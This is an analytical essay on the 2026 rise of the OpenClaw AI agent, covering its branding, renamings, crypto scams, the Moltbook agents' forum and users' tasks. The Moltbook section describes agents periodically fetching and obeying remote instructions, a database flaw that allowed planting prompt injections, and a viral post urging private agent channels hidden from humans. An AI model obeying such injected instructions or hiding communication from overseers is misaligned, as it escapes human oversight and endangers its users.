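There may not have been a single trigger. If 100 people were using OpenClaw on January 1 and word of mouth doubled their number every three days, there would be 1,600 on January 13 and 25,600 on January 25. On a chart of the month, the first two weeks would look almost flat. Steady doubling probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because the star count seems to have jumped much faster than that just before January 26. But it does make a quiet December weaker evidence against the product explanations than it seems. Easier installation, the Discord demonstrations and the first videos could each have sped up the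 doubling, and growth was already under way when Viticci's review added to it.

### Was any of it new?

Marcus called OpenClaw "eerily similar" to AutoGPT. He expected it to falsely report work as finished, as AutoGPT had, and to last only slightly longer, partly because more people had heard of it. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him, half-joking, that it was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences." uzyn reviewed OpenClaw's components and found only the heartbeat interesting.

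In response to the complaint that his project is only glue between other people's software, Steinberger asks whether Dropbox isn't just FTP, a much older way of copying files between computers, "with extra steps". He says that rearranging things and adding a few ideas is sometimes all the magic you need. The O'Reilly article accepts that none of the pieces was new but sides with Steinberger, arguing that he joined them just when models had become able to carry out plans with many steps.

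The imitations that followed support both sides. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw itself, but wrote in February that "Claws are now a new layer on top of LLM agents". He listed several smaller imitations, one with a core of only about 4,000 lines of code. Something so easy to rebuild cannot have been a great technical feat. But the imitators were copying OpenClaw's combination of parts, which they could have put together themselves a year earlier and didn't.

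The charge that OpenClaw was overhyped is harder to answer. YouTube videos promised Newton a "24/7 AI employee", but he uninstalled the software after about a week. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, concludes that OpenClaw inspired "more than its share of hype" but also showed that agents can be immensely useful. Marcus was too pessimistic, at least in comparing OpenClaw with AutoGPT. AutoGPT was largely forgotten roughly eight months after its surge, while Steinberger says OpenClaw's weekly downloads reached their highest level in the summer.

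## Where did the space lobster come from, and did it help?

Steinberger's claim that he beat larger companies by having fun is hard to test, but there is good evidence of the fun. OpenClaw's documentation includes a comic history of the project, called the lore page, and copies from different dates survive. They show how a private joke about a lobster grew along with the software, and how the project rewrote the joke after Anthropic objected to the original pun.

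### A lobster in a time machine

At first the WhatsApp relay wrote like Claude Code, which Steinberger found friendly to the point of flattery. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that friends on WhatsApp don't write that way, so he described how he wanted the agent to talk to him, and told it to write its own standing instructions and name itself. It became Clawd, which sounds like Claude and contains the word "claw". It isn't clear whether the agent or Steinberger thought of the name. When he tried to recall where the lobster came from, he broke off and said only that it was originally a lobster in a TARDIS, because he is a big fan of *Doctor Who*.

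*Doctor Who* is a British television series about the Doctor, who travels through time and space in a ship called the TARDIS. In Steinberger's version, the agent was the lobster and the program around it was the ship. He couldn't call the program TARDIS, so he called it CLAWDIS. That name replaced Warelay at the top of the README on December 3, and Willison's list of the headings shows a lobster emoji replacing a satellite dish the same day.

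A January 4 copy of OpenClaw's lore page, *The Lore of CLAWDBOT* (2026), turns this into a myth. Clawd was "born from Claude's weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, "but raised on Peter's chaos". It needed a TARDIS to live in, but it was a Space Lobster, not a Time Lord.

The page then breaks the name Clawdbot down as "CLAW + TARDIS", which fits the project's earlier name, CLAWDIS, but not the new one. The project dropped the old name on January 4, and the timestamp on the lore page is six minutes later than that of the new heading in the README. Most likely someone, or a coding agent, replaced the old name throughout and left the explanation unchanged.

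Other lines under the name make sense only to people who know the series. The software is "bigger on the inside (130k tokens!)", presumably a reference to how much text the agent could take in at once. It "occasionally makes strange noises", as the TARDIS does when it lands, and is "definitely not stolen from Gallifrey", where the Doctor stole the TARDIS.

The best-known catchphrase also comes from Doctor Who. The Daleks, armored creatures who are the Doctor's oldest enemies, shout "Exterminate!" The lobsters shout "EXFOLIATE!", which means to scrub off dead skin. According to the page, the first destroys civilizations and the second "promotes good skincare". Clawd could also send voice notes with the word.

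The Lobster's Creed imitates a soldier's or a monk's vow, and ends with a promise to exfoliate its enemies with kindness. Some of its lines come from real mishaps. Clawd promises not to "dump directories to strangers", which it had done on December 3, and not to tweet without permission. It also promises to "use heredoc for exclamation marks", a line meant for programmers. A command line can treat an exclamation mark as an instruction to repeat an earlier command, and a heredoc passes text through unchanged.

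The page also recounts things the agent did in its first two weeks. After a joke about giving it legs, the agent compiled prices for walking robots, from $40,000 to $74,500, while Steinberger "nervously checks credit card access". Mario, the friend who had talked it into posting the directory, claimed that he and the agent were having an affair in private messages. The agent checked its message logs and answered, "Nice try Mario".

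A header on the page recommends reading it before writing documentation or interface text that refers to the lore. Coding agents wrote almost all of the project's code, so the header was probably meant at least partly for them. If so, it was an easy way to keep the joke consistent, since an agent that read the page could use the lobster lore in whatever it wrote next.

### Anthropic asks for a new name

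Steinberger said he changed the name from CLAWDIS to Clawdbot because CLAWDIS was awkward to say and he loved the short web address he had found for the new name. He didn't expect the project to get big, but it did, and an Anthropic employee then emailed him.

He has described the exchange several times, with small differences. On the evening of January 27 he appeared on TBPN, a live technology talk show, and said the company had been "really nice" and had sent someone internal instead of its lawyers. OpenClaw's announcement three days later said Anthropic's legal team had "politely asked us to reconsider". He gave Fridman the fullest version, in which the first email was friendly but told him to change the name fast. He asked for two days, and then got a second friendly email saying the lawyers were getting uneasy.

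The lore page mentions only one email. In Moltbot's January 27 copy of the page, it arrives at 5 a.m. and Steinberger settles on the new name by 6:14. The two accounts are consistent if this was the second email. Steinberger said on TBPN that evening that "additional pressures" had made him change the name immediately, which supports the longer account. If he had gone two nights without sleep by then, as he told Fridman, the first email came around January 25, just as the number of stars was starting to rise quickly.

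Most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from Steinberger, and news outlets have described it quite differently. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that he changed the name at Anthropic's request, whereas The Information later wrote of "legal threats". That phrase is stronger than anything Steinberger has described, though an email that mentions uneasy lawyers implies that legal action might follow.

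The request was understandable, because trademark law is meant to prevent customers from confusing one company's product with another's, and Clawd and Claude sound the same. Even the human-typed transcript of the Fridman interview mixes them up, with Steinberger registering the domain "ClaudeBot" and talking to "my agent, Claude". One of the TBPN hosts thought Anthropic could hardly ignore such a popular name, however it was spelled. The software also had known security problems and full access to its users' computers, so anyone who heard that "Claude bot" had leaked a password could reasonably have blamed Anthropic.

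A later dispute gives some idea of how Anthropic handles such cases. In July 2026 it sued Abnormal, a security firm, over Abnormal's logo. By Anthropic's account in Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026), it again began with a polite request, asking Abnormal to change the logo shortly after a redesign in 2025. It sent a formal demand in November, was refused again in April and raised the matter once more in June. Unlike Steinberger, who gave in within days, Abnormal kept refusing for months before Anthropic sued.

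Under Anthropic's terms, Steinberger said, he also had to hand over the old web addresses and could not redirect visitors to the new ones, so old links would lead to an error page. He worried that people would then search for the software and land on a copy containing malware. He thought there must be a safer way to protect a trademark, but admitted he hadn't looked into the law much.

The request was also awkward because the project had to drop its reference to Anthropic's product while sending the company paying customers. Steinberger recommended Claude Opus to users. It was his favorite model for the agent, partly because it was the only one whose jokes made him laugh in a group chat.

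### How Moltbot won

The new name, Moltbot, came from a 5 a.m. session on the project's Discord server. Members proposed hundreds of names, including Shelldon, Pinchy, Thermidor (a lobster dish), Nacre and Scuttlebot. It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* calls this a vote, but the lore page gives no count and records only that Moltbot won and that Steinberger "called it".

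His own explanation gives the members a smaller role. He told Fridman that he had been trying to buy a matching set of web addresses, that no name was perfect, and that he took Moltbot because "that was the set of domains I had". The members may well have preferred it too, but a name had little chance of being chosen if its web address wasn't available.

Lobsters have hard shells that cannot stretch, so they grow by molting, which means shedding the old shell and forming a bigger one. This suited a project that had to change its name because it was growing. The January 4 version of the lore page discusses Daleks and skincare but doesn't mention molting. By the end of January 27, the page had a new equation, "MOLT + BOT", and a new name for the agent, Molty. In the creed, Molty's vow to remember that "molting is growth" had replaced a promise about heredocs, which readers could understand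 only if they knew how a command line treats exclamation marks.

### Stolen accounts and a fake coin

A freshly molted lobster is soft and easy to eat until its new shell hardens. The project was similarly vulnerable on January 27, although it had not meant the molting comparison to suggest this.

Steinberger had two browser windows open on X. In one he renamed the project's account to Moltbot, and in the other he was about to give the old name, @clawdbot, to an empty account so that nobody else could take it. In the about five seconds it took him to move the mouse between windows, someone's script claimed the old name. The account that now had that name began promoting coins and spreading malware.

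He moved on to GitHub, where the renaming page confused him and he renamed his personal account by mistake. By the time he noticed, about 30 seconds later, someone had taken his old name there as well and was serving malware from it. He then went to npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript software. He had reserved an account there but not the main package name, which he lost during the minute it took to upload his files. None of the three services held a released name for its previous owner.

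Friends at X and GitHub helped Steinberger recover his accounts. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reported that the GitHub takeover had been resolved, but that recovering the X account was expected to take another day. Steinberger told Fridman that he had been close to crying and to deleting the project. He kept it because other people had already put time into it and had plans for it.

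The people waiting for those names wanted them because of crypto coins, which anyone can create in minutes, name after something popular and hope to sell. Promoters had done this on a small scale with Steinberger's earlier project VibeTunnel. With Clawdbot, they came into the Discord server about every half hour, despite its ban on talk of finance, and filled his notifications on X. Some urged him to collect a share of the trading fees, which they presented as support for the project. He answered publicly, "I will never do a coin."

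The largest of these coins was $CLAWD. Binns (2026) writes in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that scammers launched it during the name change and that it reached a value of $16 million before it collapsed. The peak is widely reported, but the launch was probably earlier. Protos reports that the coin already existed before the renaming, and Steinberger had been fending off coin promoters for days.

MEXC's *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash* reports that the token's value fell from about $8 million to under $800,000 once Steinberger denied any connection to it. The token had therefore already lost half of its $16 million peak value before his denial.

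The $16 million also doesn't measure what buyers lost, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If there are a billion coins and the last one sold for 1.6 cents, the total is $16 million, even if almost nobody has paid that price. Binns adds that the scammers "banked millions". That is possible, but the peak value doesn't show it, and calculating a reliable figure would require the records of individual trades.

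Other scammers made GitHub profiles listing themselves as "Head of Engineering at Clawdbot" and used them to promote coins. Steinberger wrote "this is cinema" as he watched all this.

In the middle of it he told Molty to "make yourself a new face", and the agent produced more than 20 pictures with an image generator, including space potatoes, baby lobsters, bartender lobsters in suspenders and a logo for a made-up company called STARCLAW SOLUTIONS. When asked to make the mascot five years older, it put a man's face on a lobster's body. Within minutes, coin promoters had paired the result with Handsome Squidward, a popular image from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* in which the sour-faced Squidward has a chiseled jaw and cheekbones. The new picture became "Handsome Molty".

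The picture was funny even to people who knew nothing about agents, GitHub or *Doctor Who*. It was also a failure of the software, and the project put it straight into its official history.

### The third name and its slogans

Steinberger never liked the name Moltbot. He slept on it again, thought of OpenClaw, and this time planned the change in secret. He called "Sam", evidently Sam Altman of OpenAI, to ask whether the company objected to "Open" in the name. He paid $10,000 for a business account on X to claim the handle @openclaw, which had been idle since 2016. Contributors listed every account name they had to secure, while he invented decoy names and watched X for leaks. Codex took about ten hours to change the name throughout the code.

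The name in the README changed from Moltbot to OpenClaw at 3:15 a.m. Central European Time on January 30, about 56 hours after Moltbot first appeared there. It was still the evening of January 29 in the United States, which may be why some accounts give that date. According to OpenClaw's current lore page, the team gathered at 4 a.m. GMT, almost two hours after the README changed, and finished the public move within three hours. By the page's account, the announcement got 200,000 views in the first 90 minutes. Within minutes, scammers were selling a $OPENCLAW coin with artwork the team had released 20 minutes earlier.

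The slogans from that night were all puns on *claw* with a Western theme. A contributor called ELU drew a banner reading "The claw is the law". "Yee-claw" plays on the cowboy's *yee-haw*, "claw abiding citizens" on *law-abiding citizens*, and "clawntroversy" on the controversy the project had just been through.

The current lore page also misreports the project's earlier names, because they were carelessly replaced with "OpenClaw" in accounts of events that took place before that name existed.

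| Part of the lore page | January 4 | January 27 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name explained | CLAW + TARDIS | MOLT + BOT | OPEN + CLAW |
| The agent | Clawd | Molty | Molty |
| What the agent dislikes, besides social engineering and requests for its directory | "Mario's 'tests'" | "crypto grifters" | "crypto grifters" |
| What the agent vows always to remember | To use heredocs | That molting is growth | That molting is growth |
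| The name Steinberger picks at 6:14 a.m. | | moltbot | openclaw |
| The handle lost on X | | @clawdbot | @openclaw |

The current page gives the false impression that the Discord members chose OpenClaw on January 27 and that scammers stole its handle that day. The January 27 copy has the right names because it was written within hours of the events, but it is still a comic account by people who had been up all night.

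### How a joke could spread software

The lobster's simplest advantage was that every phone already had it as an emoji. Users could add it to a post or profile name without explanation, and other users would recognize it. In February, a row of crustacean emoji on a GitHub profile helped Willison identify the account as a probable OpenClaw agent. A company logo is harder to use this way because people have to find the image first and may feel they are advertising.

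The project also distinguished the agent from the software. Clawd was Steinberger's own agent, and Clawdbot was the program it ran on, so everyone else had to name theirs. Matt Schlicht, who started Moltbook, named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. People tell stories about a named character more readily than about a program, and a post about what Clawd Clawderberg did last night can interest readers who would skip a list of features. The lore page encouraged this by describing every user's agent as "equally real, just loading different context". The naming also worked without the lobster theme, as when Scientific American's reporter called the agent Cy and still had a story to tell.

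The joke helped more specifically on January 27, when the project had to change its name. A forced name change normally looks like a defeat, and this one came with stolen accounts and malware. The project announced that lobsters molt to grow, and some of the coverage adopted the idea. Laravel News' *Clawdbot Rebrands to Moltbot After Trademark Request From Anthropic* told its readers, mostly web programmers, that the team had "leaned into" the metaphor instead of treating the request as a setback. It's FOSS repeated the lore page's phrase about "a polite email asking for a name change" word for word. The joke gave writers a short, friendly version of events when the other available stories were about fraud.

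It also gave people a group to belong to. The January 30 announcement thanks the "Claw Crew" and every "clawtributor", a title that covers people who wrote code, reported a bug, joined the Discord server "or just tried the project". Few software projects give a title to someone who has only installed the program. The lore page lists those who helped overnight as heroes and describes what each did. One made the logos, and another secured the Discord address and removed malware. Steinberger couldn't yet pay his maintainers, so a comic title and a place in the official history were among the few rewards he could offer.

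The pun on Claude may also have helped. Anyone who heard the name Clawdbot in January could guess that the bot ran on Claude, and some probably assumed that Anthropic had made it. This gave the project free publicity from a much better-known product, through the kind of confusion that trademark law is meant to prevent. By the time Steinberger had to give up the name, the project no longer needed it and kept gaining stars just as fast under a name that didn't refer to Claude.

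### The lobster was there in December

The dates are strong evidence that the mascot did not cause the surge by itself. The lobster had been at the top of the README since December 3, and the creed and the Daleks were in the documentation by January 4, but the project stayed obscure until late January.

The renamings came too late to have started the surge. When Steinberger appeared on TBPN on the evening of January 27, the hosts marveled at a chart that went straight up and asked how he had coped with the past 72 hours, which puts the start at about January 24. Steinberger also says that Anthropic wrote to him just as the project exploded. The surge therefore caused the renaming.

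The name changes may have prolonged the excitement. Each one gave reporters something new to write about and users a reason to explain the software again to people who had missed it. But the changes also broke links, sent some people to hijacked accounts and left readers to work out that three names meant one program. The daily star counts are too rough to show which effect was stronger.

Anyone who held the $CLAWD coin stood to gain if more people heard about Clawdbot, so some of the posts about it on X in those days were probably sales talk. Those posts would have reached some people who then tried the software, and put off others.

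The star counts can't show how much the mascot helped, because everyone who starred the project in January saw the lobster on its page, so there is no comparison group. A first step would be to check whether, before January 24, posts with a lobster spread more widely than posts without one. AutoGPT is a rough comparison. It went viral under a plain technical name, so an agent can go viral without a funny animal.

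People who wrote about OpenClaw at the time tended to treat the lobster as an extra. IBM's account of OpenClaw's popularity begins with demonstrations, memory and the feeling of having a digital employee, then adds, "If that weren't enough, its mascot is an adorable 'space lobster'". The people who arrived in January do seem to have come because of what the agent could do, while the lobster made it easier to remember and more fun to talk about.

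The lobster probably mattered more for what people called the software afterwards. When the project became OpenClaw, the programmer Reece was a little sorry to lose the name Moltbot, which he thought had personality, but noted that "they can still lean on the lobster branding". By the time Karpathy wrote about "Claws" three weeks later, imitators had names such as zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw. Willison agreed that the term was catching on and pointed out that it came with its own emoji. In China, where the pun on Claude and claw doesn't translate, users said they were "raising lobsters".

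## What part did Moltbook play?

Moltbook, which took its name from Moltbot, was a web forum where AI agents posted, commented and voted while humans watched. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026, the day after OpenClaw was first forced to change its name. Within three days, general news outlets were running screenshots of its posts, and many people first heard of OpenClaw as the software behind them.

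### How an agent joined

Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer his email. By his account in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini and described a Reddit-like forum where only agents could post directly, and the agent then wrote the code. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, quotes him as wanting to give bots a place to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind."

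An owner only had to send their agent one message, with a link to a skill file and a request to follow it. Willison reproduced the main instructions. The agent downloaded a few more files, registered an account and sent its owner a link. The owner then claimed the account by posting on X. The agent also added an entry to its heartbeat checklist, so that whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it fetched new instructions from Moltbook and followed them. It could read, comment or open a new section, called a submolt, without further instructions from its owner.

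The claiming step probably helped the site spread, since each owner who completed it posted about Moltbook on X. The fetching step was riskier because anyone who controlled the website could send instructions to every agent that visited. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse this or lose control of the site.

On January 30, Moltbook's front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, so at least nine in ten agents had not yet written a post.

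### Why the screenshots traveled

The most upvoted post in the first days described a coding task that an agent had handled well, according to *Best Of Moltbook*, a selection by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The second most upvoted was a complaint in Chinese about forgetting. Its author called it "embarrassing" to lose track of things when OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation, and had registered a second account after forgetting the first.

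Most of the posts people shared were stranger than the one about coding. *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, an early roundup, lists a post titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" In a submolt called m/blesstheirhearts, agents wrote affectionate complaints about their owners. Another agent wrote "The humans are screenshotting us," which Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) quoted on January 31.

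The best-known religion was Crustafarianism, also called the Church of Molt. Its founding post, from January 29, included the line "63 Prophet seats remain." The religion had five tenets, a website and a growing scripture. Forbes and then Axios reported on it and its belief that "Memory is sacred," a joke about software that has to read its own notes at the start of every session.

On January 30, Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who later wrote about "Claws", shared screenshots on X of a Moltbook post calling for private spaces where nobody could read what agents said to each other, "not the server, not even the humans". He called what was happening on Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Elon Musk said the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence.

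These posts were easy to share because they were short and people could understand them without installing anything or knowing about OpenClaw. A story about an agent sorting someone's inbox interests people who want their own inbox sorted, but almost anyone will read what a machine supposedly writes about its owner. Readers also disagreed about whether the posts were real, and each side had a reason to share them.

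The subjects the agents wrote about are not very surprising. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that models have learned from both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent that has to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Claude, which powered many of the agents, was also known to drift toward discussing consciousness and existence when two copies talked to each other. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

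The screenshots also gave a misleading picture of the site. By Li's count, about 10 percent of posts made before the site shut down at the start of February were about consciousness, but only 0.5 percent were about Crustafarianism and 0.4 percent expressed hostility to humans.

### Humans posing as bots

Business Today (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's finding that a human pretending to be a bot wrote the post Karpathy used as an example. Platformer lists other fakes that spread on X, including a supposed test in which bots proved they were bots by clicking a button 10,000 times in under a second.

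People could easily pose as bots on Moltbook. An agent posts by sending Moltbook's server a short web request containing the post's text and a secret key, and a person can send the same request. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, got in by copying the commands meant for agents. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), a report for The Verge, pointed out that ordinary social networks have the opposite problem of bots posing as people.

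The claim on X didn't help, because it checked who owned an account, not who wrote its posts. Someone even registered a fake account for Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and got it verified through the real Grok's account on X. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests that publicly asking Grok to repeat the confirmation may have been enough. In February, Moltbook added a lobster-themed math puzzle in garbled text that a model could solve faster than a person, but a person could still pass by giving the puzzle to a model.

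Some people had money at stake. An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, which alarmed human readers until they learned that its owner had made the messaging app it preferred. Another agent, Shellraiser, declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site by Alexander's estimate. A coin named after Shellraiser was supposedly worth $4.35 million. MOLT, a coin named after the site, rose by more than 1,800 percent in a day. As with $CLAWD, holders of these coins stood to gain from any publicity.

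### The open database

The security firm Wiz found a worse problem within minutes of looking at the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the site's database. Such a key is normally harmless because the database has rules limiting what each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set any. Anyone could therefore read the secret keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services.

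Anyone could also change the posts. Wiz tested this by editing one, and pointed out that an attacker could have planted prompt injections for thousands of visiting agents to read. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it. Wiz first contacted Schlicht on the evening of January 31, and he finished fixing the problem a little over three hours later.

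There is no sign that strangers rewrote the famous posts this way. But those posts date from when the database was open, so the agents' names on them are weak evidence of who wrote them.

Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The average is misleading because registration had no limit and a single script could create thousands of accounts. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had his own agent register a million. If the total already included those accounts, they made up two-thirds of Moltbook's claimed population.

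### How far were the posts the agents' own?

Li tried to measure this from the gaps between each account's posts, in a study covering 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over two weeks. An agent woken by its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average, so perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

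Li classified 15.3 percent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six popular themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

I think these figures overstate human involvement. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it. The one long gap would give it a score of about 1.4, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the shutdown. Agents could also skip a visit or decide they had nothing to post, which makes the gaps uneven without any human help.

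Li uses the restart to check the method, but the paper is inconsistent about which accounts came back first. In one passage, human-run accounts did, because the other agents had to wait for their owners to renew their keys. In another, the heartbeat-driven agents did, because their keys didn't need renewing. The 54.8 percent is safer to read as the share of accounts that posted irregularly.

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what text the model was given before it wrote. They analyzed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 47,379 agents, and inspected the OpenClaw code that assembles the model's input. They concluded that the output depended mainly on the agent's identity files, its instructions, and whatever else was in the input at that moment, such as stored notes and other agents' posts. Most of the apparent learning between agents was each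 agent responding to the text it had just read.

In one of Alexander's examples, an Indonesian owner used his agent to remind the family to pray five times a day. When a post on Moltbook discussed moving to a different model, the same agent replied with an Islamic view of the question. It could have written about religion without being told to, because its ordinary work had already put the subject into its files.

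Dube and colleagues also classed 47.9 percent of comments as having little substance, such as greetings, promotion and stock replies. In their data, the number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on January 31, which is a much better indication of the forum's size than the 1.5 million registrations.

*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that even the posts by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy." One expert in that article overstates the point by saying that nothing happened on the site without explicit human direction. An agent with the heartbeat entry could return and post while its owner was asleep. The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism says this happened, although Alexander suspects that a human helped keep the religion going.

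Moltbook probably had too many comments for people to have typed them all. When Alexander told his agent to take part, it wrote comments much like the others. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examines three agents. Agents in the study adapted an old practice from Islamic scholarship, tracing a saying through everyone who passed it on, to decide which skills to trust. Lewis argues that technical signatures in the three agents' posts rule out a human directing the agents. These signatures are good evidence that a machine produced the posts, but an owner could still have shaped them through the agent's files.

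AI agents probably wrote most of Moltbook, with their owners choosing each agent's character, often the topic and sometimes every word. The most famous posts are the least reliable evidence of what agents did by themselves, because people had the most reason to fake them.

### Did Moltbook make OpenClaw popular?

Moltbook cannot explain the original surge, because OpenClaw already had about 69,000 GitHub stars when Moltbook opened. OpenClaw also did not clearly gain stars faster in the two days after the opening than in the two days before.

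Moltbook also needed OpenClaw to gain many members. Its first agents mostly belonged to people who already ran the software, and Platformer says OpenClaw had captivated Silicon Valley by then. Moltbook helped OpenClaw too, since its front page sent visitors without an agent to OpenClaw's website.

Moltbook explains the general news coverage much better. Willison says that a *New York Times* reporter contacted him after reading his post about Moltbook. The resulting article, from February 2, covered both projects, but its headline was about a social network for bots. On February 5, the German broadcaster DW called Moltbook "the new talk of the town". Huamani's Associated Press report introduced OpenClaw mainly to explain where the forum's agents came from. It would have been much harder to interest such a wide audience in a free program for managing email.

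This coverage probably contributed to the second wave of attention in February, though nobody can say how much. Some of it also discouraged people from trying the software. Platformer told its readers not to install OpenClaw or connect it to Moltbook unless they had a spare laptop with nothing important on it, and Karpathy soon called the forum a "dumpster fire". In early February, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not.

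Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. It also hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The forum is still running, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 agents that have been active there. That is far more than in its first week, but far fewer than the 1.5 million Moltbook claimed then.

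## What useful work did people hand over?

Clawdbot's website said the software "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights." People who wrote about their first days with it, in January and February 2026, mostly described other work. They mentioned morning briefings most often, and several of their agents spent much of the time building new abilities for themselves.

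### The morning briefing

Viticci, the MacStories reviewer, called his agent Navi and talked to it on Telegram. He connected it to Gmail, his calendar, the note-taking app Notion, the to-do list Todoist, Spotify, and his home's speakers and lights. Every morning it sent him a report on his calendar, notes and tasks, with an audio version and "silly artwork". When he wanted it to answer voice messages aloud, it found the documentation of ElevenLabs, which sells artificial voices, asked him for his account details and made three test voices for him to choose from.

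Viticci's most practical example replaced an automation on Zapier, a service that links other online services. Each Friday, after his weekly newsletter went out, Zapier detected the new issue in a feed, added one to the issue number and created a Todoist project for the next issue. Viticci asked the agent whether his Mac mini could do this instead. The agent suggested checking the feed every few hours and set everything up after five minutes of back and forth.

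The agent's contribution was to write a short program, which then runs as ordinary software. A timer starts it, and it needs no further decisions from a language model. Viticci could inspect the work by opening the files on his Mac. He concluded that there was "no going back after wielding this kind of superpower." But he says he had the idea "last night", and the review came out on a Tuesday, so the program had probably not yet handled a real new issue.

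Newton read that review and tried something very similar. On his own laptop, he connected the agent to an email account, his calendar, Notion, Todoist and Capacities, a second note-taking app. He then spent the week working on what he calls in Platformer "a highly personalized morning briefing". He admits this sounds boring, but it would test all the connections at once and give him something he could not have built himself.

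The ten-minute setup was the "high-water mark" of his time with the software. The briefing broke in ways that persuaded him to uninstall the agent. A few days later he wrote in Platformer that the promise of an assistant working around the clock had been "a mirage", and that the software was unsafe to use without serious technical expertise.

Two experienced reviewers asked for much the same report from many of the same apps, but only one got a report he wanted to keep. A briefing is hard to get right because it has to work every day and depends on several services at once, so small failure rates add up. Viticci may also have minded repairs less. He says he learned more about servers and timers that week than in almost two decades of tinkering, and he counts that as part of the software's appeal.

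Other users asked for briefings. The press report *Moltbot Is Taking Over Silicon Valley* describes a user named Peguine whose agent, Pokey, briefs him in the morning, arranges meetings, resolves calendar conflicts and handles invoices. "It was magical," he says.

This kind of service existed before OpenClaw. Reece (2026) compares the heartbeat to ChatGPT Pulse, an OpenAI feature that prepares a daily update. Pulse was his favorite product of 2025, and he thought OpenClaw offered the same thing "with much more power". OpenClaw users could add any app the agent could reach and change the report by asking.

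### An Amazon order from start to finish

In early February, Seth Robinson, a programmer in Kyoto, gave his agent a credit card. His post, *I gave an AI my credit card and let it loose on Amazon*, is unusually clear about what the agent did and where he had to help.

Robinson first limited the damage OpenClaw could do. He installed it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and gave the agent its own Gmail address, Apple account and web browser. The card worked only on Amazon's Japanese site and had a limit of $300 a month. He estimated that at worst he would lose $500 and "a bunch of throwaway accounts".

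Robinson started with research. He could ask for a report on any subject from the Messages app on his iPhone and get a PDF back. At first, the agent had trouble with images, failed to link its sources properly and sometimes used old information. Robinson pointed out the faults one at a time and asked it to find the cause, and it saved what it learned in a research skill. The biggest improvement came when he told it to reread each report, looking for outdated or contradictory passages and for questions a curious reader might ask.

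Robinson's agent wrote a six-page report on the previous day's Japanese election and what it meant for foreigners in the country. He checked it for accuracy, thought it "seemed ok" and put the PDF online so his readers could check it too. After that, the agent sent him a news report at about eight every morning, with a section on that day's festivals in Kyoto.

Robinson then told the agent to open an Amazon account, using a delivery address from a website and its own Gmail address. The agent worked by repeatedly taking a screenshot of the browser window, choosing where to click, and clicking. It got stuck on a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, which Robinson solved. It also got stuck when Amazon asked to verify a phone number, so he used a real one that the agent could not control. The agent typed in the card details itself.

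The agent could now buy things, but Robinson had to coach it to send him product pictures and shipping costs before a purchase and to prefer items with Amazon's Prime delivery. It saved these instructions in a text file for later orders. He then sent a message asking for spicy chips, and the agent bought them.

For a second test, he sent a photo of some wipes and asked for a refill. The agent found the right kind, asked whether he wanted one pack or six, and told him how much he would save by buying six.

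Handing over the chip order saved Robinson almost no effort, since anyone with an Amazon account can order a bag in a minute or two. The wipes are a better example of useful work because he did not have to find the product's name or compare the packs. But he had to set everything up first. If the setup and coaching took three hours and each order saved him two minutes, he would need 90 orders to get his time back.

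Robinson's son may have had a better deal than his father, who had already done the installation. The boy got a useful service and didn't know or care how it worked. Robinson let him message the agent, which would not buy things for him. During their chats, it began checking the web every day for Japanese news about a Pokémon card game, and it messaged him only when it found something new.

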